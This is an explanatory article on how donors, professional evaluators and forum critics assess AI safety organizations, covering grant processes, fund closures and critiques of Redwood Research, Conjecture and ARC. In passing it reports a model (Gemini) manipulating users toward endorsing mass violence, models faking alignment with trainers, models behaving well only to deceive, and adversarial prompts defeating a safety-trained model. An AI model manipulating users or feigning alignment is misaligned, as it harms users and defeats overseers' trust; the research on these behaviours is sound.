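For his quick review of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks, Dickens looked at six pieces of AI work that the institute had highlighted. He judged three slightly useful against extinction risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful, and thought it a little more likely than not that the world would be better off without the institute. Donors can check that reasoning, but six public samples are weak evidence about fellows whose main work happens inside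 government.

Dickens's top choice was the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests messages about AI risk, followed by PauseAI US, which organizes protests and lobbies Congress. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US but only $5,000 to the Fund, because he didn't want to supply too much of its small budget. He had already given $5,000 to PauseAI's global organization. The Center for AI Policy, his third choice, has since shut down.

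The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Dickens had collected examples of people who failed to change institutions from within and ignored successes such as Abraham Lincoln. He also worried that campaigning against AI companies would use up goodwill that might persuade them to spend more on safety at a critical moment. Dickens agreed that his examples were one-sided and said the criticism had made him less certain, but he thought the goodwill argument relied on several strong assumptions. Another commenter called donations to PauseAI US harmful on balance and alleged that some people at one of its protests felt deceived when they learned what OpenAI was really doing with the Pentagon.

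In 2025 Dickens reviewed research on protests and found better evidence than he had expected that peaceful protests work. But the strongest studies covered nationwide protests, and PauseAI's are small. He planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000, partly because nobody else was running letter-writing campaigns on AI bills. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for PauseAI, put its yearly budget at $440,000 and its staff at three, so his gift would cover about a month's costs.

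### Should small donors pay for lobbying?

In 2026, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* took Dickens's preference further and urged individuals to move gifts from research charities to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. It argues that companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless a law requires them to use it. Individuals, unlike the big foundations, can freely pay for lobbying. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000.

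These figures exaggerate the gap. The industry's total covers eleven large technology companies, which also lobby on issues such as tax and competition law, and the other figure covers only one group. A funding gap also doesn't show how much an extra dollar would achieve.

The essay includes a useful calculation for donors who would lose a tax deduction by switching. Take someone with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million to a research charity:

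- Under the federal rules that began in 2026, gifts up to 0.5% of income earn no deduction. That leaves $975,000 to deduct.
- At the top rate of 35%, the deduction saves $341,250, so the gift really costs $658,750.
- The donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group for the same personal cost. Lobbying is the better choice if each dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research ($1 million ÷ $658,750).

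Donors may lose nothing on smaller gifts. For example, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in total gets no federal deduction either way. The calculation leaves out state taxes and doesn't apply to gifts of shares, such as Anthropic stock.

Dickens agreed with the direction of the essay's argument but objected to dividing groups by tax status. Charities such as MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI also do advocacy, and he thought most of them were short of money too. The author accepted that the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status, but kept tax status as a guide to which groups the large funders will neglect. Another reader corrected the claim that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 were for policy work. The author had searched for the word "policy" and missed at least five grants of more than $1 million, though all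 five went to charities, not 501(c)(4) groups.

Small donors could not give to Dickens's favorite lobbying group, ControlAI, which was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Lobbyists also do much of their work in private, which makes them hard to compare. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on politics, wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best lobbying groups. He gave no calculation there, and Dickens passed the figure on without checking it.

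Money has since reached part of this gap. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026, political committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while the industry's best-known committee reported no new donations for the quarter. The case for small gifts is now probably stronger for groups that organize the public. Gates (2026) called these groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates used to run one of these groups, and most of the groups in that roundup wrote their own descriptions.

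### Three ways of reviewing the same field

| | Larks | Mowshowitz | Dickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research groups, including those at companies | Fund applicants and others, across many kinds of work | 28 groups connected with AI policy in 2024 |
| Time | No total given, but a huge amount of work | More than the fund required, but too little for full investigations | One to two hours per group |
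| Main test | Quality and quantity of papers for the budget | Whether the group is a good choice for donors who share its aims | Whether it openly works to slow AI and needs money |
| Unfavorable opinions | Criticized individual papers, but mostly avoided attacking weak groups | Left groups out silently | Named five groups he would not fund |
| Corrections | Took them in comments and removed one group at its request | Offered to correct or remove entries, but not to debate them | Sent no drafts to the groups, but invited readers to change his mind before he gave |

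After publishing the 2018 review, Larks removed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative at the group's request and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. Granting such requests is courteous, but it lets a group escape a review it dislikes. Dickens risked being unfair by publishing harsh opinions after an hour or two of work, but he gave donors information that the other two reviewers often withheld.

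The reviewers also disagreed with professional evaluators. In 2024, Founders Pledge recommended seven AI policy groups, including the three that Dickens liked least. A donor has to decide whose assumptions about AI are more believable.

### Did readers move any money?

Mowshowitz's opinions directly influence grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whether or not anyone reads his posts. Most of the evidence that readers act on these reviews comes from comments. Some donors told Larks, occasionally years later, that the reviews had helped them, but they generally didn't say how much they gave. The most prominent reader Larks heard of was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman did as a result.

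One reader of Dickens's posts gave almost $30,000 in a year and credited the posts with inspiring a large part of the giving. About 70% of the money went to AI policy groups, and most of that went to Palisade Research, which Dickens had ranked fourth. The donor couldn't say where the money would have gone otherwise.

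## Charity evaluators and donor advisors

Larks and Dickens worked mostly from public material. Professional evaluators can often see more, because charities have a reason to share internal records with someone who may give them a large grant. Paid staff also have time to call references, ask other funders what they plan to fund, and return a year later to check the results.

*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes one such investigation with the names removed. Another funder had referred a technical project to Longview Philanthropy. Longview's staff questioned that funder, consulted two independent experts, collected references on the people involved and considered what would happen without a grant. They then made part of the grant conditional on the first year's results. A reviewer who spends an hour or two on each group can do very little of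 this.

Large donors get the most personal advice. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving more than $100,000. Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. Smaller donors have to rely on recommended lists and public funds.

### Longview Philanthropy

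Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. By November 2026 it listed 37 staff, ten of them in its AI program. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how a project gets a grant:

1. Staff and outside experts draw up a long list of projects and pick out the most promising.
2. Investigators ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how able the key people are, and how it could fail or do harm.
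3. They settle the remaining questions and the budget, and write down predictions about the results.
4. If at least two team members think the opportunity is exceptional, Longview recommends it to donors in a written report. The report includes the best case against the grant, the predictions with their probabilities, and a plan for tracking progress.
5. After the grant, staff check in regularly and ask themselves whether they would make it again. They investigate afresh before renewing it.

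Most of these written reports go only to the donors. For the public, Longview ran the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which covered AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons and published yearly reports. Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025. That was about 2% of the more than $75 million Longview directed that year.

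The public fund also had stricter requirements than the private ones. Its grantees needed a case for their work that a wide range of donors could understand, and Longview favored groups that would benefit from many small backers. In 2024 the fund gave $733,000, more than half of that year's grant money, to six civil society groups that were helping to draft the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Support from many donors helped these groups show that they were independent of any single interest.

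Private funds let Longview support riskier or confidential projects. Longview has said publicly that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but it offers its report on those grants only to people considering giving more than $100,000. Outsiders therefore have little to judge the fund by except the reputation of its staff. Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but declined to endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, which pays for work on whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. He feared that the Digital Sentience Fund would draw people towards the wrong questions, though he said he had barely looked into it. The fund's manager replied that roughly 50% of the money went to field-building and 40% to research.

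### Founders Pledge and the testing of frontier models

Founders Pledge runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that is open to everyone. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the organization's reasons for five AI grants totaling $1.16 million.

The argument starts from what governments were about to do. The EU AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models on August 2, 2026. In June, President Trump had ordered American agencies to test such models for hacking ability before release. Founders Pledge thought these agencies were too small to do all the work themselves and would have to rely on outside experts. About two-thirds of the money went to three groups that could help:

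- FAR.AI, a safety research group, received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. It had already found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google responded by building its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.
- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force running similar tests for the EU AI Office before the August deadline.
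- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000. One model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the conditions they used. The coalition wrote a common format for results, which the US government's testing center has adopted, and the grant pays for a public dashboard.

The other two grants were meant to protect and coordinate existing work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge believed that political support for the institute was weakening and that defending it would cost far less than rebuilding it. Future Matters received $301,600 to help about 130 organizations respond jointly to events. Dozens of groups had each worked out a response separately when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

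The FAR.AI grant has the best evidence behind it, because Google changed its model after seeing the group's results. But Google acted voluntarily and in response to an embarrassing finding, so a regulator may not get the same effect from a new set of tests. For all five grants, Founders Pledge explains the theory of change and why the timing mattered, but not how likely it thought each project was to succeed, what the best objection was, or which other projects it turned down. Longview gives its private donors a likelihood of success and the best objection.

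Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows that the organization's fund took in $8.25 million that year, granted $1.68 million and had $7.46 million left in December. That balance could cover more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it within the next few quarters, but a donor at the end of 2025 had good reason to ask how much another donation would add.

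### Evaluating the evaluators

Donors who rely on professional evaluators and grantmakers still have to choose among them. In 2023, Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that encourages people to give more and to give effectively, began evaluating these professionals. Its researchers recommend the ones they trust and generally don't evaluate charities themselves. They also use the results to allocate Giving What We Can's own pooled funds. One of these, the Risks and Resilience Fund, aims to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

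Giving What We Can's first round of evaluations covered two evaluators in each of three areas: global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. For catastrophic risks, the researchers chose the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, then called the Longtermism Fund. Six of the 16 fundraising groups the researchers surveyed had said they might rely on Longview if it got a good review. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the average evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence.

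The researchers started with a long list of questions, including these:

- Whose interests does the evaluator count, and what does it consider a benefit?
- Is it looking for the best opportunities, and does it have a clear standard for recommending them?
- Does it use all the available evidence and allow for what other funders will do?
- Does it have enough staff time and expertise, and how many candidates does it reject?
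- Would it gain anything by recommending a particular charity?
- Does it explain its reasoning and admit its mistakes?

They then chose the questions that could change their decision and asked the evaluator to comment on them. For Longview, these were the quality of its process, the cost-effectiveness of its past grants, and how its fund compared with the Long-Term Future Fund.

Longview gave the researchers some private information on every grant the public fund had made, including nearly all the reasoning behind several. It also shared its internal procedures, an annotated list of its advisers, and material on six other grants or investigations. It had removed some sensitive details, including the calculation behind the size of one grant. The researchers saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so they learned little about how it rejects projects.

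Townsend was impressed by the process. He looked for missing considerations and bad inferences in the technical grant described above and found none that mattered. However, he did not know the technical area and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. He could check more in an older grant to an organization he knew. Longview had not fully checked its forecasts about that organization, so Townsend compared them with public information and found that the organization had done as well as Longview expected or better.

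Townsend also found some inconsistency in Longview's process. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. In at least one case, it had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Longview ranked its options informally, without a common measure of benefit or a fixed standard for funding. Townsend came to accept this approach because Longview considered few enough projects to compare them directly.

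Giving What We Can thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic selection process and plenty of room for more funding. It mainly criticized the fund's managers for recording too little of their reasoning and replying to applicants too slowly, which it blamed largely on rapid growth. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, one of the managers reported that the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and agreed that it had not stayed fast and reliable.

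The two funds differed in several ways that could matter to a donor:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grants | Many small ones, often to individuals or new projects | A few large ones, mostly to bigger organizations |
| Share of grants related to AI | Higher | Lower |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Grantmaking process | More room for improvement | Less room for improvement |
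| Chance that another funder would have paid | Lower | Higher |

The last row makes the comparison difficult. When the Emerging Challenges Fund pays for a project that one of Longview's rich clients would otherwise have funded, the fund's small donors in effect pay for whatever the client supports instead, perhaps Longview's next choice. Townsend therefore had to judge Longview's other grants as well as the fund's.

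Giving What We Can found no good reason to prefer either fund, so it recommended both and planned to split the Risks and Resilience Fund's money equally between them. The equal split was reasonable, but the researchers chose it because they could tell little about cost-effectiveness, not because they had found the two funds equally good.

A recommendation meant only that, among the options the researchers had evaluated, none was clearly better. For catastrophic risks, they had evaluated two options. The researchers had first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could literally claim to do so. The researchers then explained that they had meant the weaker standard.

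The recommended list included both GiveWell's charities and the two risk funds. The researchers had been able to check GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations but had nothing similar to check for the funds. A donor reading the list could easily have assumed that the evidence for both was equally strong. In the discussion of *Review of past grants*, a critic wrote that donors to such funds expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. A commenter begged people not to expect this of anyone funding work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist."

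### The evaluator had started the fund

Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed at the start of his report. It had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the launch announcement and the public grant reports. Both organizations also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can handed the fund over to Longview completely.

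Townsend criticized his own organization's part in this. Longview's internal documents almost always discussed a grant's possible harms and the case against it, but Giving What We Can left these out of the public reports it wrote, so small donors had been getting a more favorable account than Longview's staff.

The conflict still matters for one of his reasons for recommending the fund, that its scope suited the new Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can had pushed for the older fund because it wanted a default choice for a wide range of donors, and it wanted the same from the newer one, so the older fund's scope was almost certain to suit it. His praise for Longview's process rests on better evidence, but readers can't see the documents and must rely on his description of them.

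Three outsiders, two of them from Founders Pledge, commented on a draft. Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's own catastrophic risks fund the following year. It evaluated Founders Pledge's global health fund in 2024, but by August 2026 it had not evaluated the catastrophic risks fund.

### Both recommended funds close

By August 2026, both recommended funds were closing. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were leaving, and Longview wanted to concentrate on major donors. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) gave December as the target for a result. Giving What We Can does not appear to have published one by December 5, and even a favorable result would leave donors without a recommended fund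 for AI safety.

EA Funds has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can decided that its 2023 verdict on the old fund did not apply to the new one, because the new fund has different managers and a somewhat different purpose. It considered it a good sign that the old managers had handed over about $1 million that they could have distributed as grants. The new fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, once it has grants to examine.

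Gifts that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. The nuclear fund may get a share of later gifts, and Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes the 2027 evaluations. If no evaluator passes, Giving What We Can's staff expect to choose grants themselves with advice from experts, although the organization set out to leave that kind of evaluation to others.

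In its notice closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview Philanthropy directs small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund. Longview had not evaluated that fund in depth, and part of that fund's money had gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can hopes to resume regular grants in the second quarter of 2027, around when most holders of Anthropic stock will become free to sell.

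### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) was an early attempt at public evaluation. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many work on preventing human extinction. Sempere set out questions one would have to answer to quantify each organization's impact, but he did not produce estimates that could rank the organizations.

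A later forum discussion, *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, asked why nobody evaluates and recommends longtermist charities the way GiveWell does in global health, instead of only making grants and telling donors "just trust us." A guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that they would love to fund an evaluator if someone could run it well. Other commenters gave reasons why there wasn't one.

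One reason was a lack of demand. A few large funders supplied most of the money and had their own staff to investigate grants, and people who could run a public evaluator tended to prefer jobs with those funders or in the field. One commenter guessed that at least the top fifth of organizations would get funded anyway, so a good rating would change little. The commenter also thought reviews would quickly go out of date, because many organizations were young and the field was changing fast. The first part of this argument is weaker now that thousands of people at AI companies may soon have money to give.

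Having more donors does not solve the problem of confidentiality. Townsend could not publish details of individual grants and told readers they would have to trust his judgement to a significant extent. If an evaluator published everything it learned, people would soon stop sharing sensitive information with it.

Donors also disagree about which work could succeed. If an evaluator adopts one view of AI, its rankings may mislead donors who hold another. The evaluator could rate groups separately within each type of work, but a skeptic questioned how many subfields have an agreed way to judge the quality of research.

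The longest argument was about whether anyone could estimate impact at all. One commenter proposed measuring it in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, and gave two quick examples:

- A campaign has a 4% chance of passing a law that would cut the risk by one percentage point. Its expected value is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.
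- The field has done about 3,000 person-years of research and solved 1% of the alignment problem, and a full solution is half of what is needed to avoid catastrophe. An average year of research is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms.

On these figures, the campaign is worth as much as 240 years of research. The commenter called both estimates terrible but thought that ten hours' work on each would greatly narrow the uncertainty. That may be too hopeful for the campaign estimate, because the commenter also mentioned that a badly designed law could raise the risk by five points instead. If a well-designed law would cut the risk by one point, the campaign does harm on average when the chance of a bad law is more than one in six. Ten hours of research is unlikely to settle whether that chance is 10% or 25%.

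A biosecurity researcher objected that projects can get useful feedback long before anyone knows whether they prevented a catastrophe. For example, a team trying to detect pandemics early can test whether it finds known viruses in genetic data. The reply was that such results help to compare similar projects, but using them to estimate a reduction in risk requires several more guesses, such as how likely the next pandemic is to come from a known virus. The researcher also worried that a final number would mislead donors who didn't know how it was calculated, and wanted charities to publish their own rough calculations so that readers could see their assumptions.

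Staff at Founders Pledge said their method falls somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, depending on what each field allows. Another commenter suggested an evaluator that publishes useful information without ranking anyone. For AI safety, such an evaluator could confirm whether a company uses a group's tests, report how many months of funding the group has left, and check whether last year's forecasts came true.

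## Critical reviews of organizations on public forums

Some critics publish long assessments of individual AI safety organizations without being asked by the organization or a funder. They usually post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety research first appears, or on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone, including the organization's staff, can respond in the comments, so donors can read the replies alongside the assessment.

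In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began a series of critical reviews titled "Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs". One of its two main authors was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They chose large organizations, with about $10 million or more in funding, that had received little outside evaluation. They thought newcomers were judging these organizations by their fame, while people who knew of problems discussed them in private. The reviews drew on papers, interviews, conversations with current and former staff, and the authors' own observations.

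### Redwood Research

Omega published its review of Redwood Research in March 2023, after Redwood had seen a draft and sent corrections. Redwood was about two years old and had received $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A third of the money paid for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran for AI safety groups and funders.

Omega thought the other $14 million had bought too little research. Conferences had accepted only two of Redwood's papers, and Omega considered the best one no more impressive than work by a few independent researchers and PhD students. Omega also put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $3 million a year, and doubted that Redwood had produced 3.5 times as much. But that ratio seems to include the money for Constellation. By Omega's figures, Redwood spent about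 $6.6 million a year on its own work, 2.2 times the center's funding.

Omega blamed much of the problem on a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Its main example was a project to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone gets hurt, even when people searched for prompts that would make it fail. The model still failed on ordinary prompts. Omega called this predictable, because hundreds of researchers had tried for almost a decade to make models reliable against such attacks and had not succeeded.

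The review also reported burnout, dismissals with little warning and job trials of up to four months. Omega attributed these claims to conversations with unnamed staff and visitors. It suspected that Open Philanthropy had not supervised Redwood strictly enough, since one of the funder's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board and members of the two staffs had personal relationships with each other.

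Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, conceded that research output was too low and that Redwood's most important error had been growing too quickly, which had given some employees an unexpectedly bad experience. Two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. But he denied that Redwood had misunderstood the earlier research on attacks, and said its best work was causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of what happens inside a model.

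Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that Omega's method would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years, because a critic can always explain after a project fails why the failure was obvious. Steinhardt also rated Redwood's technical chief, Buck Shlegeris, as highly as a researcher at a top university, which led some of Omega's contributors to raise their opinion of Shlegeris.

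In another exchange, Nuño Sempere pointed out that Redwood's whole budget was not necessarily too large just because cheaper researchers could match its best paper. Omega then argued more precisely that Redwood could have done the same research for $4–8 million over two years, partly by not expanding projects before it was confident in them. Neel Nanda replied that Open Philanthropy would probably not have given the savings to other labs, because its grantmaking was limited by time to investigate grants, not by money. If so, Redwood may have been inefficient without depriving other groups of much funding.

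Omega corrected the funding figures and withdrew an anecdote about Constellation after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. Larks, who writes the yearly charity reviews, called a claim about social pressure at Constellation too broad to mean anything, and Omega rewrote it. In the comments, an anonymous account, apparently belonging to a former employee, described an awful experience at Redwood, and a moderator reminded readers that anyone can create such an account. A woman who worked at Constellation commented that she felt very comfortable there.

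Redwood had begun to change course before the review appeared. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that around December 2022 they lost confidence in their work on models' inner workings. They also say that in a project on finding hidden triggers in models, they were slow to notice that simple methods beat their sophisticated ones. This supports Omega's doubts about Redwood's research judgement, though it also shows that the staff were finding the mistakes themselves.

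Redwood is now best known for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-written reference page, also lists studies Redwood did with Anthropic on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims. OpenAI also chose Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, another reason not to treat the 2023 verdict as current.

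### Conjecture

Omega's second review, in June 2023, was harsher. It covered Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded in late 2021 to do alignment research for profit. Conjecture had raised about $10 million, mainly from venture capitalists, and had grown to at least 22 staff.

Omega wrote that Conjecture's published research, taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short and often preliminary academic publication. Omega complained of unclear hypotheses and selective evidence, and argued that investors who cared little about safety would push the company towards building more powerful AI.

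The most serious claims concerned Leahy, the chief executive. Omega said he had told investors that Conjecture was mainly interested in products and told safety funders something else, and that the company had exaggerated its standing to government officials. It gave no details because its sources had asked for confidentiality. It also said that Leahy, as a student, had built a language model and wrongly claimed it was as good as OpenAI's GPT-2, an error he had admitted publicly. Omega advised people to work elsewhere and funders to give nothing until Conjecture had improved its governance and research.

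Conjecture saw a draft of Omega's review and called it a "hit piece". Its leaders agreed that their research output had been weak, as they had said in public, but declined to answer point by point. They said Omega had obscured the private conversations so much that no one could respond to them. They also accused Omega of using confidential discussions from August 2022 between Conjecture, a group of regrantors and FTX's charitable fund. Omega replied that more than 90% of the review came from public information and its authors' own impressions. It removed one conversation and some figures on growth plans, softened the tone, and made Leahy's admission clearer.

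Readers disagreed about how soon to expect results. Omega later argued that $10 million pays for 33 years of one researcher's work at $300,000 a year, enough to test several ideas. But Conjecture had raised that money and may not have spent it all. One commenter thought that only about eight people had contributed to the published research. Even if all eight had worked full time from the company's founding until the review, they would have done about 12 years of work in total.

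The same commenter argued that public advice against working somewhere needs very strong evidence. Another replied that nobody demands such evidence when people recommend an employer, so a stricter rule for criticism would leave readers with too favorable a picture. The first commenter then agreed that the standard should be the same for both, but still wanted Omega to word its advice more cautiously. Omega revised its advice, adding which kinds of people might reasonably choose to work at Conjecture.

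Alfour has since moved into political campaigning. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at the lobbying group ControlAI have briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom support their campaign for binding regulation. Omega had feared that Conjecture's contacts with officials would reduce goodwill toward the field. The count is some evidence against that, but it is self-reported and isn't evidence about Conjecture's research.

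### Critics who sign their names

More recent critics have written under their own names and focused on research plans. David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC supported him in writing about its plans even though he had become very skeptical of them, and it recommends his posts on its website.

ARC wants to find formal explanations of why an AI model behaves as it does. If a model behaved well in training for one reason and later for another, the change could be a warning of deception. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) points out that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" simply because that is the man's name. ARC's method has to accept such facts without explanation. But if it can also accept "this model behaves well" without explanation, it will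 miss a model that behaves well only to deceive people. Matolcsi knew of no reliable way to separate the two cases.

One ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone this problem, but after talking to colleagues conceded that ARC could not avoid it in any realistic use, because the models that matter learn from real-world data. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC reported a different plan. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, and to take only facts about outside data as given. ARC should be able to calculate how much losing the queen hurts the program's chances more accurately than by playing a set of games and counting the results.

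Matolcsi's objection therefore applies mainly to a plan that ARC has replaced. The new plan is more ambitious, but it lets donors check whether ARC can explain models in these closed settings. Matolcsi also admitted that in more than a year at ARC he had never managed to describe its plans in a way its leaders fully recognized, and an outside reviewer would probably find this even harder.

In 2026, Richard Ngo criticized the new alignment group Resolution in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He fears that its plan to automate alignment research will speed up AI development, since a system that can do alignment research could probably also make AI more powerful. Ngo also had a personal grievance, because Resolution had offered him a research job and then withdrawn the offer over fears that his political posts and a course he taught would put off other recruits. He disclosed this at the start and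 said he could not recommend working there.

Ngo wrote down his worry about automation and shared it with Resolution during the interviews, before it withdrew its offer, so losing the job did not cause the worry. He also claimed that withdrawing the offer showed Resolution lacked the character to handle dangerous research, but this claim depends much more on his side of the dispute. Much of the discussion that followed was about his politics, which won't help a donor judge the research plan.

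### Anonymity and the right of reply

*Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to Omega, appealed to the right to face one's accuser. It argued that an anonymous critic could have a rival organization or a personal grudge, and proposed that a small panel of trusted people privately check critics' credentials, funding and interests. Omega had already told readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. A commenter noticed that the response was also posted from a throwaway account, and took that as a sign of how much people feared the consequences of criticism.

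Such fear is reasonable. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money, so a researcher who criticizes one of its grantees also questions the judgement of a likely future funder. Matolcsi and Ngo could sign their names at less risk, because Matolcsi had left ARC for a job at the European AI Office and Ngo described himself as better off than many younger researchers.

Anonymity weakened the Redwood review less than the Conjecture review, because readers could check Redwood's grants, papers and staff. The claims about Leahy's honesty came from unnamed sources through unnamed authors, and Omega couldn't always reveal when an author was the source. When a reader found the evidence too vague to act on, Omega replied that it should still raise issues that rest on trust, and advised anyone considering a job at Conjecture to ask people they knew. That advice is sensible for someone with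 contacts in the field, but most small donors have none. The proposed panel would help them only if it also heard from the sources.

Showing a draft to the organization it criticizes catches some errors and takes little effort. In 2025 the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, criticized the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the draft for errors. He still disagreed about the methods but accepted some objections and promised changes. A response to the critique, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, led to an argument about whether it was fair to call the models "bad", and one commenter defended titotal partly because titotal had talked with the forecasters before publishing. The project published a successor to the model that December.

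### Why the reviews are rare

The Redwood review took at least 50 hours to write. In *Omega's Shortform*, Omega described spending many weekends on the Conjecture review and several more hours in one week answering comments. The review's non-technical author found the hostile replies hard to take and thought people would have worded them differently to someone who wasn't anonymous. Reviewed organizations also have to spend time responding, which is partly why Omega chose ones large enough to spare some staff. A five-person group might spend a week answering a single post instead of doing research.

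The authors received no pay or public credit for the reviews. They planned to cover Constellation and Anthropic next but announced a short break, and a reader later regretted that the series had not continued. One person who strongly disagreed with both reviews offered to help with future ones because they thought the collapse of FTX had shown the need for more scrutiny.

No funder appears to have said publicly that one of these reviews changed a grant. Longterm Wiki lists $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. The drop fits Omega's advice, but Redwood had already shrunk and was changing direction. Coefficient later gave it the $36 million grant that Stan reported. Omega noted that the main effective altruist funders had mostly turned Conjecture down already.

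While considering a request from Apollo Research, then a new safety group, Manifund publicly asked Omega for its opinion. In the discussion of Redwood, Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy was neglecting excellent academics. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker admitted having been too slow to contact people on a list Steinhardt had sent months earlier. The grantmaker promised to talk to several of them in the next quarter and expected to agree with many of his suggestions.

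## Judging applications from individual researchers

Evaluators can examine a large organization's grants, staff and papers, but a person who applies for six months' pay may have no employer, no accounts and only one unfinished paper. The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the few funders that regularly took such applications. According to EA Funds, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. The fund is now closing, but it described its evaluation method in unusual detail.

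### One application in August 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explains how the fund scored applications and gives fictional examples blended from real ones. In one example, a gifted recent graduate with a master's degree in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months working on safety tests with a senior researcher.

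Maya could apply at any time of year without an introduction. The fund had run three rounds a year until Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, introduced rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal guesses that this brought in good projects that other funders would not have considered. An earlier program used a short application form. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* explains that long proposals would have taken too much time for small, speculative grants, but acknowledges that a short form is unfair to projects that are hard to describe briefly.

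The chair assigned each application to one manager, called the principal investigator, and pushed for the ones that looked most promising to get attention first. Most managers spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund alongside other jobs. Half of applicants heard back within 29 days, but the average wait was 54 days because a few people waited much longer. An applicant with a job offer may have to accept it before hearing back.

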